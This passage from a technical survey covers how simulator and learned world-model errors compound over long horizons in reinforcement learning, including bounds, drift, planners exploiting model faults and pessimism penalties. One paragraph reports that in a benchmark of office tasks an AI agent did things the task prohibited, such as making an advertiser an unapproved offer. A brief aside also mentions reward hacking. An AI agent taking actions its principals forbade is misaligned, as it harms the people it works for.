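Both simple bounds reach the largest possible loss at H = 1/(2ε_sim), here 500 steps, and tell us nothing beyond that. The tight forms stay informative up to about 690 steps with a final reward and about 1,590 with per-step rewards. The guarantee is stronger if the plan always succeeds in the simulator. The real run then matches a successful simulated run with probability at least (1 − ε_sim)^H, so at 1,000 steps the plan has at least a 37% chance of working.

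### Polynomial bounds and exponential decay

The lemma's simple bounds grow in proportion to H or H², whereas (1 − ε)^H falls exponentially. As with the quadratic loss in imitation learning, these results are compatible, because the chance of at least one mishap in H steps, 1 − (1 − x)^H, can't exceed the sum of the chances at each step, Hx. The chance and its bound are close when Hx is small. For small x, the chance of a mishap is about 0.095 at Hx = 0.1, 0.63 at Hx = 1 and 0.99 at Hx = 5, where the linear bound is 5.

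The two formulas also measure different things. (1 − ε)^H, where ε is the action error rate, is the probability of success under the previous section's assumptions. (1 − ε_sim)^H, where ε_sim is the transition error, is only a lower bound on the probability that two runs stay identical, and runs that diverge may both succeed.

To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 with a final reward, the lemma's simple bound requires ε_sim to be at most 0.05/H, which is about 0.0006 for the 80-step puck task and 0.00005 for 1,000 steps. Hardly any physical simulator could meet this requirement, because a consistent one-millimetre error in where the puck stops can raise the total-variation distance to 1. Yet policies trained in simulators do work on real robots, so the requirement is sufficient but far from necessary.

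Refining the algebra won't close the gap between the guarantee and practice. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's result that any improvement must come from the objective used to train the simulator. Another option is to assume more about the task, most usefully how much its actions differ in value.

### From model error to wrong actions

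The coupling argument also limits where simulator error can lead the agent to a wrong action. With a final reward and k steps left, every action's simulated score is within kε_sim of its real score, so the agent can choose wrongly only where the action gap is at most 2kε_sim. For ε_sim = 0.001, this means gaps of up to 0.02 with ten steps left and up to 0.2 with a hundred. The guarantee is weakest for the earliest choices in a long task, and with 500 steps left, no gap is wide enough to rule out a mistake.

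Even these limits are conservative, because errors in the same direction partly cancel when two actions are compared. In the earlier example, the simulator rated both the push from behind and the push from the side too highly, so the difference between their ratings was off by only 0.15.

The loss from a wrong action is the difference between the best available score and that action's score. An agent's total loss is the sum of these losses along its path, averaged over runs. Suppose the best policy always completes an 80-step task. One agent picks a slightly inferior action at every step, losing 0.001 each time, and so succeeds 92% of the time. Another makes a single mistake that loses 0.9 and succeeds 10% of the time. Counting every wrong action equally would give the first agent an error rate ε of 1 and the second an ε of 1/80, and (1 − ε)^H would then predict success rates of 0% and 37%.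 The share of wrong actions is a poor predictor of the outcome because many wrong actions do little harm, while a few make failure almost certain.

Estimation errors do the most damage when the gap in value between actions is about as large as the errors, according to *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016). But errors also spread from one state to another, so the agent may choose badly even when the gap is wide. A very bad action can look best if it leads to a region whose value the agent greatly overestimates. For example, if a simulator leaves out a hole in the table, a route across the hole could look like the quickest way to the edge.

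*How Does an Approximate Model Help in Reinforcement Learning?* (Feng, Yin and Yang, 2019) uses the link between model error and action gaps to give a condition under which direct transfer is exactly right. Rewards are at most one point per step, with discount factor γ. Suppose the simulated rewards are within β of the real ones, and for every action the absolute differences between simulated and real transition probabilities add up to at most β. (This sum is twice the total-variation distance.) The best achievable scores in the simulator and in reality then differ by at most β/(1 − γ)². If the real action gap is more than twice that amount in every state that offers a choice, the simulator-optimal policy is also optimal in reality. With γ = 0.99 and β = 0.001, the gap must exceed 20 points on a scale of 100, and few tasks have gaps that large at every step.

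A simulator that fails this test can still reduce the number of real samples an agent needs. Any action whose simulated score is below the best by more than twice the largest possible error in a score can't be the best in reality, so the agent can ignore it when learning from real experience. The number of real samples needed then depends on how many actions remain. If the simulator gives all the actions in each state the same score, it rules out none of them, and in the worst case the agent needs about as many real samples as it would without a simulator. Feng and colleagues assume that the agent can sample any action in any real state on demand, which a robot arm usually can't do.

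#### When there is no gap

When actions are continuous, there is no gap between the best action and the next best, because a push slightly harder than the best one is almost as good. The effect of simulator error then depends on how sharply the real score falls away from its peak and how smoothly the error varies between neighbouring actions. Suppose the real score of a push is 1 − x², where x is its deviation from the ideal strength, and the simulator adds an error of 0.1x. The simulated score peaks at x = 0.05, where the real score is only 0.0025 below its maximum, even though the simulator's error at x = 1 is 0.1.

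Wang, Blanchet and Glynn (2026), in *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control*, analyzed this effect for scores estimated from n data points, with an error that shrinks like 1/√n. The loss in reward shrinks like 1/n if the peaks are shaped like the one above, the error varies smoothly, and states with flatter peaks are rare enough. A hundred times more data then cuts the error in the scores by a factor of ten and the loss by a factor of a hundred. They show that the error is smooth enough in models of inventory control and service allocation where the planner knows the dynamics but has to learn the randomness, such as customer demand, from data. If the simulator has the wrong physics, more data of this kind does not remove the error, though peaks of the same shape can still keep the loss small.

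### One wrong entry in an unknown place

Since ε_sim is a maximum, a simulator can have the worst possible value while being right almost everywhere. Jiang (2018), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model*, proved that finding and correcting the errors with a little real-world practice can be hard even if the simulator is wrong about only one action in one state, as long as the agent doesn't know which action and state.

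In Jiang's example, an agent moves around a grid in which a barrier of obstacles separates it from a reward. The barrier has one gate, and running into an obstacle ends the attempt. The simulator shows the barrier without the gate, so it is wrong about only one move from one square. But it contains no clue to where the gate is, and the agent has to try the obstacles one by one. The number of attempts grows with the size of the grid, just as it would without a simulator. (Naive exploration can do still worse in other environments, where Wagenmaker and colleagues show that it needs exponentially many attempts.)

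A simulator that shows a gate in the wrong place is no more useful than one that shows no gate. The agent goes there, runs into an obstacle and corrects the simulator, which leaves it with the gateless version again. Jiang therefore requires the simulator to be *always optimistic*, meaning that whichever combination of wrong entries the agent corrects, the best value in the resulting model must be at least the best value in reality. The condition works because the agent discovers optimistic errors by acting on them. For example, a policy that relies on a non-existent shortcut leads the agent to where the shortcut should be. A pessimistic error instead keeps the agent away from the place where it could discover the mistake.

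Under this condition, a simple procedure finds a near-optimal policy. The agent runs the best policy in its current model. If the real reward is close to the predicted one, it stops. Otherwise it keeps running that policy until it has enough observations of some action in some state, puts the observed frequencies into the model and plans again. With k wrong entries and an acceptable loss of η, the number of attempts grows roughly as k²H⁴/η³ and doesn't depend on the number of states or actions. The guarantee is still of little practical use for long tasks, because H⁴/η³ alone is about 41 billion for H = 80 and η = 0.1.

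Engineers often can't edit a complex simulator. For that case, Jiang gives a second procedure that ends a simulated attempt whenever it reaches an entry the agent has found to be wrong. This reduces H⁴ to H², but the agent avoids the wrong entry instead of learning what really happens there. If the simulator is wrong about what follows the only gate, the procedure ends every simulated attempt that reaches the gate, and the guarantee becomes worthless.

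If the simulator isn't always optimistic, the first procedure still matches the best value in the least favourable of the partly corrected models. For example, if the grid has a smaller reward behind another opening, the agent is guaranteed at least that smaller reward. Jiang also proves that planning and acting have to alternate. An agent that collects all its real data before using the simulator can't get a comparable guarantee, even when the simulator meets the condition.

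### What competence implies about the model

An accurate simulator is enough for direct transfer to succeed, but a single task doesn't require one, as the example of the simulator that swaps left and right showed. By contrast, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is competent at many long goals, its policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment's transition probabilities.

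The environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. Every state is reachable from every other, and the agent sees the full state. Given a goal, the agent returns a deterministic policy. A goal is either a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several such sequences. A subgoal might be to reach a certain state eventually or at the next step. The goal's *depth* is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible chance.

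For any transition with real probability P, the policy of such an agent then determines an estimate P̂ that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 at depth 100 and 0.024 at depth 1,000. Even with δ = 0.9, when the agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible one, the error is at most 0.071 at depth 1,000. For nearly perfect agents, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

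The proof infers the estimate from the agent's choices between two goals. Suppose a certain push moves the puck to a certain spot with probability 0.7. The agent must make this push 100 times and can choose either the goal that the puck reaches the spot at most r times or the goal that it reaches it more than r times. A competent agent chooses the second goal when r is small and the first when r is large. A perfect agent switches at r = 70, which reveals the probability to within about 0.01. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, which is why the bound depends on δ.

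The result doesn't extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind need not have a policy that contains any information about the transition probabilities. They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly as 1/√n.

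*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below one half, and to agents that see only part of the state. For deterministic agents, goals that offer a choice between two sequences are enough, and the error then shrinks as (log n)/n. Cifuentes also shows that, in the partly observed case, the agent can win the bets by moving at random after its first choice, so it only needs to know which outcome is more likely. This works because the goals refer to the real states and set no time limit. If they referred only to what the agent can observe, a perfect agent might not need to know the transition probabilities.

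The theorem is therefore only a partial converse to the simulation lemma. It limits the error in each transition probability separately, whereas ε_sim adds up the errors over all possible next states. It also measures depth in subgoals rather than time steps, and each subgoal may take many steps. Finally, it shows that the policy encodes a model, but not whether the agent uses one to plan.

For long tasks, the most important gap is that a recovered model can satisfy the bound while omitting rare events. Suppose a push has a 0.001 chance of knocking the puck off the table. At depth 1,000 with δ = 0.1, the bound allows an error of about 0.0015, so a model in which the puck never falls would satisfy it. The puck would actually fall in 63% of attempts of 1,000 such pushes.

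## How learned models drift and how planners exploit them

A simulator learned from data can be accurate on nearly every recorded transition and still fail over a long rollout. Its first prediction starts from a real state, but each later one starts from the previous prediction, including any error in it. If the training data contained nothing like that slightly wrong input, the next prediction is likely to be worse. Researchers call the cause of this drift *exposure bias*, because training exposes the model only to real states.

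*Model Regularization for Stable Sample Rollouts* (Talvitie, 2014) demonstrates drift in a small game called Mini-Golf. Each state is a black-and-white image, 20 pixels by 3, of a ball, a wall and a pit with a sliding cover. The agent's only decision is when to hit the ball, which gets past the pit if the cover is in the right place when it arrives. The model predicts each pixel from the patch around it in the two previous images. A patch nine pixels wide is enough for perfect predictions, but Talvitie's model used patches only seven wide. The patch around a pixel next to the ball then doesn't show whether the ball is touching a wall, so the model sometimes turns that pixel black, as if the ball were bouncing back. Real images never contain a stray black pixel, so the model hasn't learned what follows one. It gets the neighbouring pixels wrong too, and soon the image is noise. An agent that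 planned with this model, using 50 random rollouts of up to 80 steps for each choice, did no better than one that acted at random.

### How fast the error can grow

How much the error grows depends on how much the model's prediction changes when its input changes slightly. A model has *Lipschitz constant* L if, for any two states and the same action, the predicted next states are at most L times as far apart as the original states. Differences between states shrink at every step if L is below 1 and can grow if L is above 1.

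Let ε_pred be the largest distance between the predicted and the real next state when the model starts from a real state. Let e_k be the distance between the imagined and the real state after k steps of the same actions. The next error has two sources. The model starts from the imagined state instead of the real one, which shifts its prediction by at most L × e_k. Even from the real state, its prediction would be off by up to ε_pred. So

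e_(k+1) ≤ L × e_k + ε_pred.

Since e_0 = 0, the error is at most ε_pred after one step, ε_pred(1 + L) after two and ε_pred(1 + L + L²) after three. Summing the series gives, after H steps,

e_H ≤ ε_pred(L^H − 1)/(L − 1),

or Hε_pred if L = 1. Li, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Myopic World Models*, derive the same expression with L as the Lipschitz constant of the real dynamics. Their version requires the one-step error to stay below ε_pred at imagined states as well, which is hard to check.

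For H = 50, the bound is 9.9 × ε_pred when L = 0.9, 50 × ε_pred when L = 1 and 1,164 × ε_pred when L = 1.1. If the model misplaces the puck by up to 1 mm per step, these bounds are about 1 cm, 5 cm and 1.16 m. Better one-step accuracy also helps much less when L exceeds 1. Halving ε_pred doubles the number of steps for which the bound stays below a given error if L = 1, but adds only about seven steps if L = 1.1.

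The bound assumes that every error pushes in the same direction and that the model is as sensitive everywhere as at its most sensitive state. Errors in real rollouts are usually smaller than the bound, and no error can exceed the size of the space the model predicts in. However, L is often above 1 in robotics. A finger that touches the puck slightly left of centre sends it in a different direction from one that touches it slightly right of centre, so a tiny difference before contact becomes a large one afterwards. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* lists contact-heavy tasks among those where long rollouts are most fragile.

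### Measured error growth

In practice, the shape of the curve depends on the model's design. Li, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *SmallWorlds*, compared four designs on simple physical scenes, such as a ball circling on a string, and on existing benchmarks including Atari games. The physical scenes have no randomness, and each model receives the complete state, so missing information can't explain its errors. All four models trained on the same randomly collected episodes. Each then received ten real steps and predicted the next 90 from the actions alone.

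One of the four, MoSim, approximates the equations of motion and computes each state only from the one before. Its error started small but grew exponentially with the length of the rollout. Errors grew more slowly in the other three models, a recurrent network, a transformer and a diffusion model, but slow growth can mean that a model is inaccurate from the start. For the circling ball, the mean squared error over the 90 steps was 0.0012 for MoSim, 0.018 for the diffusion model, 0.82 for the recurrent network and 0.98 for the transformer. MoSim's error started so low that it remained the lowest despite growing faster. On the Atari game Pong, where the state can change abruptly, MoSim had the highest error of the four, about eight times the diffusion model's. In a scene with a spinning top, errors eventually fell, probably because the top came to rest and its state became easy to predict.

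Later experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that a model's error can eventually grow more slowly or diverge. They tested ADM, a model trained to predict at most three steps ahead, on the cheetah, a simulated running robot. ADM's mean squared error was 0.26 after one step, 17 after 16, 26 after 100 and 34 after 200. The error grew 66-fold in the first 16 steps and only doubled over the next 184, presumably because the predicted motion already had little in common with the robot's actual motion. On the same data, MoSim's error rose from 0.28 after one step to 1.8 after 16 and 11 after 100, and by step 200 its predictions had diverged to infinity.

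Long rollouts can still be useful. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) studied *offline* reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't collect more. They trained an ensemble of 100 world models on the same recordings and ended each rollout when the models disagreed more than they did anywhere in the recorded data. On 21 of 23 tasks with 1,000-step attempts, a quarter of the rollouts lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task.

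These rollouts depended on *layer normalisation*, which rescales a network's internal features to a fixed overall size. The model predicts the change in state from these features, so the change in one step can't exceed some constant c, and after H steps the imagined state is at most Hc from where it started. The predicted states for the cheetah stayed bounded for hundreds of steps with layer normalisation, but diverged after about ten without it. Predictions within this limit can still be wrong, so Ni and colleagues also needed the disagreement test.

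### Why practice is worse than theory

Jiang (2024) points out in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that, in the discounted form of the simulation lemma, the error in a policy's value accumulates linearly with the horizon rather than exponentially. Many popular model-free methods have planning error bounds that grow quadratically with the horizon. Yet practitioners consider error compounding a particular weakness of learned models.

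Jiang attributes this to engineers usually minimising a different error from the one in the lemma. The lemma uses total-variation distance, which can be kept small by fitting a probabilistic model by maximum likelihood, with enough data and a rich enough class of models. Most practical systems instead predict a single next state and minimise its distance from the recorded one. As with the puck that stopped a millimetre away, this distance can be tiny while the total-variation distance is 1. A model trained this way can also produce states that the real system never enters, such as a Mini-Golf image with a stray pixel. If the total-variation distance were small, most predictions would be states that really occur.

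Small prediction errors have little effect on value estimates if the value of a state changes smoothly. If moving the puck by a millimetre changes its value in the model by at most 0.001, a one-millimetre prediction error can't distort the value of the previous state by more than that. This works well in linear control problems, where values are quadratic functions of the state. It fails near the edge of the table if a millimetre determines whether the puck falls. The value function that needs to be smooth is the one inside the learned model, which engineers can examine in ways they can't examine the real environment's.

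### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest way to limit drift is to keep rollouts short. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced MBPO, an algorithm that became a standard for this approach. The agent acts in the real environment and stores the states it visits. The algorithm then starts many short rollouts from randomly chosen stored states and trains the policy on the results. On a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as a leading model-free method did after 3 million.

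In a hopping task, Janner and colleagues got the best results by lengthening the rollouts from one step to 15 during training, but one-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were fairly accurate but trained worse policies, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate to be useful. Theory gave little guidance on the right length. The first version of their guarantee was best with rollouts of length zero, or not using the model at all. To justify longer rollouts, they had to measure how well the model's accuracy carried over to new policies.

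With short rollouts, the model never predicts the distant consequences of an action. In a 1,000-step task with 15-step rollouts, a separately learned value function has to estimate everything after the rollout ends. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value estimate keeps 95% of its weight after a five-step rollout, but 13% after a 200-step one. If the value function is too optimistic, fresh data from the real environment can correct it, but an offline agent gets no such data. Ni and colleagues found that overestimated values were the main cause of failure when their rollouts were short. When they ended rollouts at a lower level of disagreement, the average score on 12 locomotion data sets fell from 80 to 23, on a scale where 0 is roughly random behaviour and 100 is an expert. The best rollout length therefore depends on whether the model or the value function is less reliable.

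Another remedy is to train the model on its own mistakes. Talvitie's version, *hallucinated replay*, replaces a recorded image in the model's input with one the model has generated, but keeps the real next image as the correct answer. In Mini-Golf, the model still produced stray black pixels, but it learned that a lone black pixel turns white. This correction is a learned version of the recovery chance r in the earlier two-state chain. Planning became almost perfect, although the model's one-step predictions on real images were no more accurate. *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2017) later proved that in deterministic environments, the error on the model's own samples gives a tighter bound on the error in simulated values than the usual one-step error does. The result applies to rollouts whose actions don't depend on the state.

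Hallucinated replay fails when the environment is random. If a recorded coin toss shows heads, even a perfect model may sample tails, and hallucinated replay would then train the model to predict that a coin lying on tails shows heads a moment later. Even in a deterministic environment, the method can slow learning if the model is capable of perfect predictions. With nine-pixel patches in Mini-Golf, the hallucinating model lagged behind one trained only on real images. The lag disappeared when hallucination began after the first 50 episodes, once the model's samples resembled real images.

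Developers of video world models now use several variants, and *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) describes some of them. *Diffusion forcing* adds a different amount of noise to each frame during training, so the model learns to work from imperfect frames. *Self-forcing* runs the model on its own samples. *Frechet Forcing* (2026) points out that replacing the whole history with generated video teaches the model to redraw the scene abruptly. By the end of that history, the scene has shifted slightly from the recording, but the training target is still the recorded continuation. The paper proposes keeping the last stretch of history real. *Sword* (2026) reports that training on full rollouts can be unstable, and instead gradually raises the share of the model's own predictions in its input.

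A third approach is to predict several steps at once. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) keeps step-by-step prediction but adds the errors of multi-step rollouts to the training loss. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (Li et al.) drops the intermediate steps. Its network takes the starting state and the full list of actions and outputs the final state directly, so no prediction becomes the input to another. On the cheetah, its mean squared error after 100 steps was 0.45, compared with 26 for ADM.

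Much of this gain comes from the longer training horizon. When Li and colleagues retrained ADM on predictions of up to 100 steps for a simulated humanoid, its error at 100 steps fell from 0.78 to 0.30, close to their own model's 0.27, but its one-step error rose from 0.14 to 0.34. Direct prediction also requires learning a harder function, because the effect of 100 actions is more complicated than the effect of one. Li and colleagues tested only prediction accuracy and left planning with the model to future work. The network also needs the whole list of actions in advance, which makes it awkward to use with a policy that chooses each action after seeing the result of the last.

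Jiang shows that training on fixed lists of actions can produce a wrong model when the world is random. Some systems, including the game-playing program MuZero, train their models to predict the rewards that follow a recorded list of actions. Suppose that a reward of 1 lies behind the left or the right door with equal probability, and that the agent can look behind them before choosing, so the best policy always earns 1. A wrong model in which both doors always pay 0.5 has an average squared error of 0.25. The true model, which samples the position of the reward at random, has an error of 0.5, because its sample differs from the recording half the time. Training therefore selects the wrong model, in which looking before choosing has no value.

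Ensembles, like the 100 models that Ni and colleagues trained, are another safeguard. Their members' predictions tend to agree where training data is plentiful and disagree elsewhere, so disagreement is a rough warning of error. The average locomotion score was 80 with 100 models, 72 with 20 and 66 with five. Training the 100 models for one data set took six hours and 10.7 GB of memory on a single graphics processor. That is modest for models of this size, but large video models would need far more computing. An ensemble also misses errors that all its members share. If every Mini-Golf model works from seven-pixel patches, they all lack the same information about the wall, so their predictions can agree and still be wrong.

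### How a planner finds the model's mistakes

A model that is accurate along familiar paths can be badly wrong elsewhere, and a planner can leave those paths. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) uses the term "holes" for faults in the model in regions that the training data don't cover. It argues that training on rollouts can't repair them, because those rollouts follow the recorded actions and don't enter the holes either. Prediction error then falls, but the planner succeeds no more often. Training on the model's own samples did make planning almost perfect in Mini-Golf, where Talvitie's planner had little chance of finding a hole. It only averaged random rollouts for each available action and didn't search for the sequence with the highest score.

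A planner that does search keeps the plan with the highest simulated score, and some plans score highly only because the simulator overrates them. Suppose that N plans are equally good in reality and that each simulated score has an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation σ. A randomly chosen plan is as likely to be underrated as overrated, but the winner is always the plan with the largest error. The chance that a given error exceeds x is roughly e^(−x²/2σ²). Setting this equal to 1/N gives the level that about one plan in N exceeds:

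x = σ√(2 ln N).

The formula gives a slightly high result. For 1,000 plans it gives 3.7σ, while the exact average is 3.2σ, and for a million plans it gives 5.3σ, while the exact average is 4.9σ. If every plan really succeeds 60% of the time and σ is 5 percentage points, the best-looking of 1,000 plans will appear to succeed about 76% of the time.

In this example the chosen plan does worse than the simulator predicts, but the agent loses nothing by choosing it, because all the plans are equally good. The agent loses when the simulator is more accurate for some plans than for others. Suppose 1,000 plans stay in a well-modelled part of the table, where the real success rate is 80% and σ is 1 point. Another 1,000 go through a badly modelled corner, where the real rate is 60% and σ is 10 points. The highest predicted success rate is about 83% in the first group and about 92% in the second. The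 planner therefore almost always chooses a plan from the corner, which lowers the real success rate from 80% to 60%.

Search has a similar effect on the action error rate ε. Suppose each state offers 20 actions, and a random 1% of all actions are fatal in reality but look best in the simulator. An agent that picks actions at random makes a fatal choice 1% of the time, so it has a 90% chance of surviving ten steps. A planner makes a fatal choice whenever any of the 20 actions is one of these, which happens in 1 − 0.99^20, or 18%, of states, so its chance of surviving ten steps is only 13%. An engineer who measures the simulator's accuracy on random actions will therefore badly underestimate ε.

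This example still treats the states as independent. A planner that looks ahead can also choose a path because it leads to an overrated action, so one fault late in the plan can determine all the steps before it. Longer plans give the planner more chances to select scores that are too high. Suppose a plan's score is the sum of 80 step scores, every step offers four equally good actions, and each action's step score has an independent error of size σ₁. In a randomly chosen plan, the errors mostly cancel, leaving a total error of about 9σ₁. The planner takes the most overrated action at each step, whose score is too high by 1.03σ₁ on average, and over 80 steps this adds up to 82σ₁.

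In practice, model errors are rarely independent across plans. Plans that share most of their steps share most of their errors, so a million similar plans may offer no more variety than a few dozen distinct ones. Short rollouts also limit how much a planner can exploit the errors. Janner and colleagues found that simulated and real rewards were closely correlated in the hopping task, and that the model tended to underestimate the real reward in their other tasks.

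### When exploitation is unavoidable

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation independently of the planner. Two transition models with the same rewards, such as a simulator and reality, are *exploitable* on a set of policies if some policy in the set has a higher value than another under one model but a lower value under the other model. A simulator that overrates every policy by the same amount is not exploitable, however large its error, because it ranks the policies in the same order as reality.

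A model is *trivial* if it gives every policy the same value, and two models are *equivalent* if they rank all the policies identically. Under the main theorem, every pair of models that are neither trivial nor equivalent is exploitable on any set that contains some policy together with all sufficiently small changes to its action probabilities. An imperfect simulator that gives different values to some policies in such a set must therefore either rank every pair correctly or reverse the order of at least one pair.

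The proof compares how a policy's simulated and real values respond to small changes in its action probabilities. If a small change raises the simulated value and lowers the real one, the original and changed policies are an exploiting pair. If no policy has such a change, the two values always rise and fall together. Because a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, this local agreement extends to the whole set of policies, so the two rankings must be the same.

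Restricting the agent to good policies doesn't avoid the problem. The theorem also covers the set of all policies whose value is within any fixed margin of the best, and the set of policies that, in every state, take one action with at least some fixed probability below 1. It does not cover finite sets of policies. For the related problem of *reward hacking*, in which two reward functions rank policies in opposite orders, Skalse and colleagues showed earlier that any suitable finite set has a safe imperfect reward function. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a counterexample to the corresponding claim for transition models. A policy's value is linear in the rewards but not in the transition probabilities. The conditions under which a finite set is safe are still unknown.

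The theorem guarantees that a wrongly ranked pair exists, but the difference may be negligible, as with the firm and gentle pushes, and the planner may never compare the two policies. The paper therefore adds a tolerance, c, and counts a pair only if each model prefers its favourite by more than c. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step and discount factor γ, the *effective horizon* is 1/(1 − γ), which is also the largest possible total reward. No pair can exceed the tolerance as long as the effective horizon is at most

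½[1 + c + √((1 − c)² + 4c/ε_sim)].

The paper derives this safe horizon from Lobel and Parr's tight version of the simulation lemma and proves that it can't be improved without further assumptions. For ε_sim = 0.001 and a tolerance of 1 point, the safe horizon is about 33 steps. The approximation √(c/ε_sim) gives 32. To plan ten times as far with the same tolerance, the agent needs a simulator about a hundred times as accurate.

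This square-root rule assumes that the tolerance is a fixed number of points, even as the total available reward grows with the horizon. If the designer instead accepts errors of up to 10% of the largest possible total, the safe horizon for ε_sim = 0.001 is about 112 steps, and a simulator ten times as accurate extends it almost tenfold. The guarantee is as hard to satisfy in physical tasks as the bounds in the previous section.

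### The price of pessimism

A common defence is to make uncertain plans less attractive. Some methods choose the policy that does best in the least favourable model consistent with the data. MOReL treats highly uncertain transitions as dead ends. Others subtract a penalty from the simulated reward, equal to λ times the disagreement within an ensemble of models.

In the example with the badly modelled corner, subtracting λσ from each plan's score makes the planner switch to the best plan in the well-modelled part once λ is slightly above 1, and real success rises from 60% to 80%. But the same penalty can rule out good plans. With λ = 3, a plan through the corner that succeeds 95% of the time, both in reality and in the simulator, scores only 0.65, so the planner picks the best well-modelled plan, which scores about 0.80.

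Ni and colleagues measured this downside by adding penalties to their method, which normally uses none. They scaled the disagreement so that a typical recorded transition loses λ reward points. The table gives the average benchmark scores.

| Tasks | No penalty | λ = 0.04 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, D4RL (12 data sets) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| Locomotion, NeoRL (9) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
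| Robot hand, Adroit (3) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Maze navigation, AntMaze (4) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

Small penalties made little difference on average in the first set of locomotion tasks, but even the smallest almost eliminated success in the mazes. The right penalty did help some tasks a lot, raising the score on one hopping data set from 54 to 106. The tasks that improved needed different values of λ, and Ni and colleagues tuned other settings of their method by testing policies in the true environment. An agent that has only its simulator can't run such tests, so it can't reliably tell whether a penalty will help or hurt.

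The comparison also depends on this method, whose long rollouts already limit overestimated values. The best penalised methods from other researchers averaged slightly higher on the D4RL locomotion tasks (84 against 80) and scored much higher in the mazes. The method without penalties did best on recordings of poor behaviour, where a better policy has to do things the recordings rarely show.

Ni and colleagues illustrate why with a choice between two slot machines. The recordings cover only the first machine, which pays out half the time. The ensemble's predictions differ about ten times as much for the second machine, so a large enough penalty keeps the agent on the first for all 100 plays, even if the second would pay every time. An agent without the penalty tries the second machine briefly and then settles on whichever pays more. The agent loses a few payouts if the second machine is worse,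 and gains on most of the remaining plays if that machine is better.

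## Repeated attempts without learning

An agent that fails on the real table can try again, but whether that helps depends on whether the next attempt repeats the same errors. Two agents illustrate this on a task of H steps in which any wrong action ruins the attempt. The *simulator-trained agent* follows the simulator-optimal policy, which is wrong in reality at a random fraction ε of states. The *slipping agent* follows the best real policy, except that at each step it accidentally takes a wrong action with probability ε.

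The slipping agent is doing ε-greedy exploration around the best policy, which means it takes a uniformly random action with probability ζ and otherwise follows that policy. With A actions, the random action is the right one 1/A of the time, so the error rate is ε = ζ(1 − 1/A). With four actions, ζ = 0.067 gives ε = 0.05.

### Fixed errors and redrawn errors

On its first attempt at a new task, each of the two agents succeeds with probability (1 − ε)^H, averaged over many tasks. For ε = 0.05 and H = 100, this is 0.59%.

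When retrying a task, the slipping agent slips at different steps each time, so each attempt has an independent 0.59% chance of success. Its first success comes after about 169 attempts on average, and it has a 99.7% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. The simulator-trained agent's errors stay the same. Unless its policy or the environment is random, it gets the same result each time it retries a task, so the share of tasks it has completed at least once stays at 0.59%.

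Errors that are the same on every attempt make testing easier, because an engineer needs only one test run per task. When the agent that slips at random succeeds, the engineer learns almost nothing about its next attempt, which still has a 0.59% chance of success.

Agents built on language models show a mixture of the two patterns, failing some tasks on every attempt and others only on some attempts. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested several models on 507 business tasks, running each task 20 times. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 46% of runs. It failed 77 tasks every time, completed 44 every time and had mixed results on the other 386. If each task always had the same outcome, there would have been no mixed results, but if every run of every task had carried the same 46% chance of success, practically every task would have had them. A model that can complete most tasks may still do so unreliably.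 Kimi-K3 completed 94% of the tasks at least once, the highest share of any model, but its estimated chance of completing a task 20 times in a row averaged only 18%.

Counting attempts until the first success also leaves out the harm that failed attempts can do, which an employer can't ignore. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday office work, the best agent completed 84% of 94 tasks at least once in three runs, but only 50% all three times. In half of the 32 tasks with mixed results, the agent did something the task prohibited during a failed run. In one task, for example, it made an advertiser an unapproved offer in some runs.

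How quickly repeated attempts solve a set of tasks depends on how the chance of success varies between tasks. For a single task with a chance p per attempt, the probability that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. The average over many tasks falls more slowly, because the hardest tasks remain unsolved. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is 1/(k + 1), so nine attempts leave 10% of tasks unsolved and 99 attempts leave 1%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves more generally that the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls like k^(−b) if and only if the density of tasks near p = 0 behaves like p^(b − 1).

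### Random actions on a combination lock

If the simulator-trained agent sometimes acts at random, it has a chance of avoiding its fixed errors. This chance is easiest to calculate for a *combination lock*, a standard test problem in reinforcement learning. The lock has H states in a row and A actions. At each state, one action leads to the next state and all the others make the attempt fail. The only reward comes at the end.

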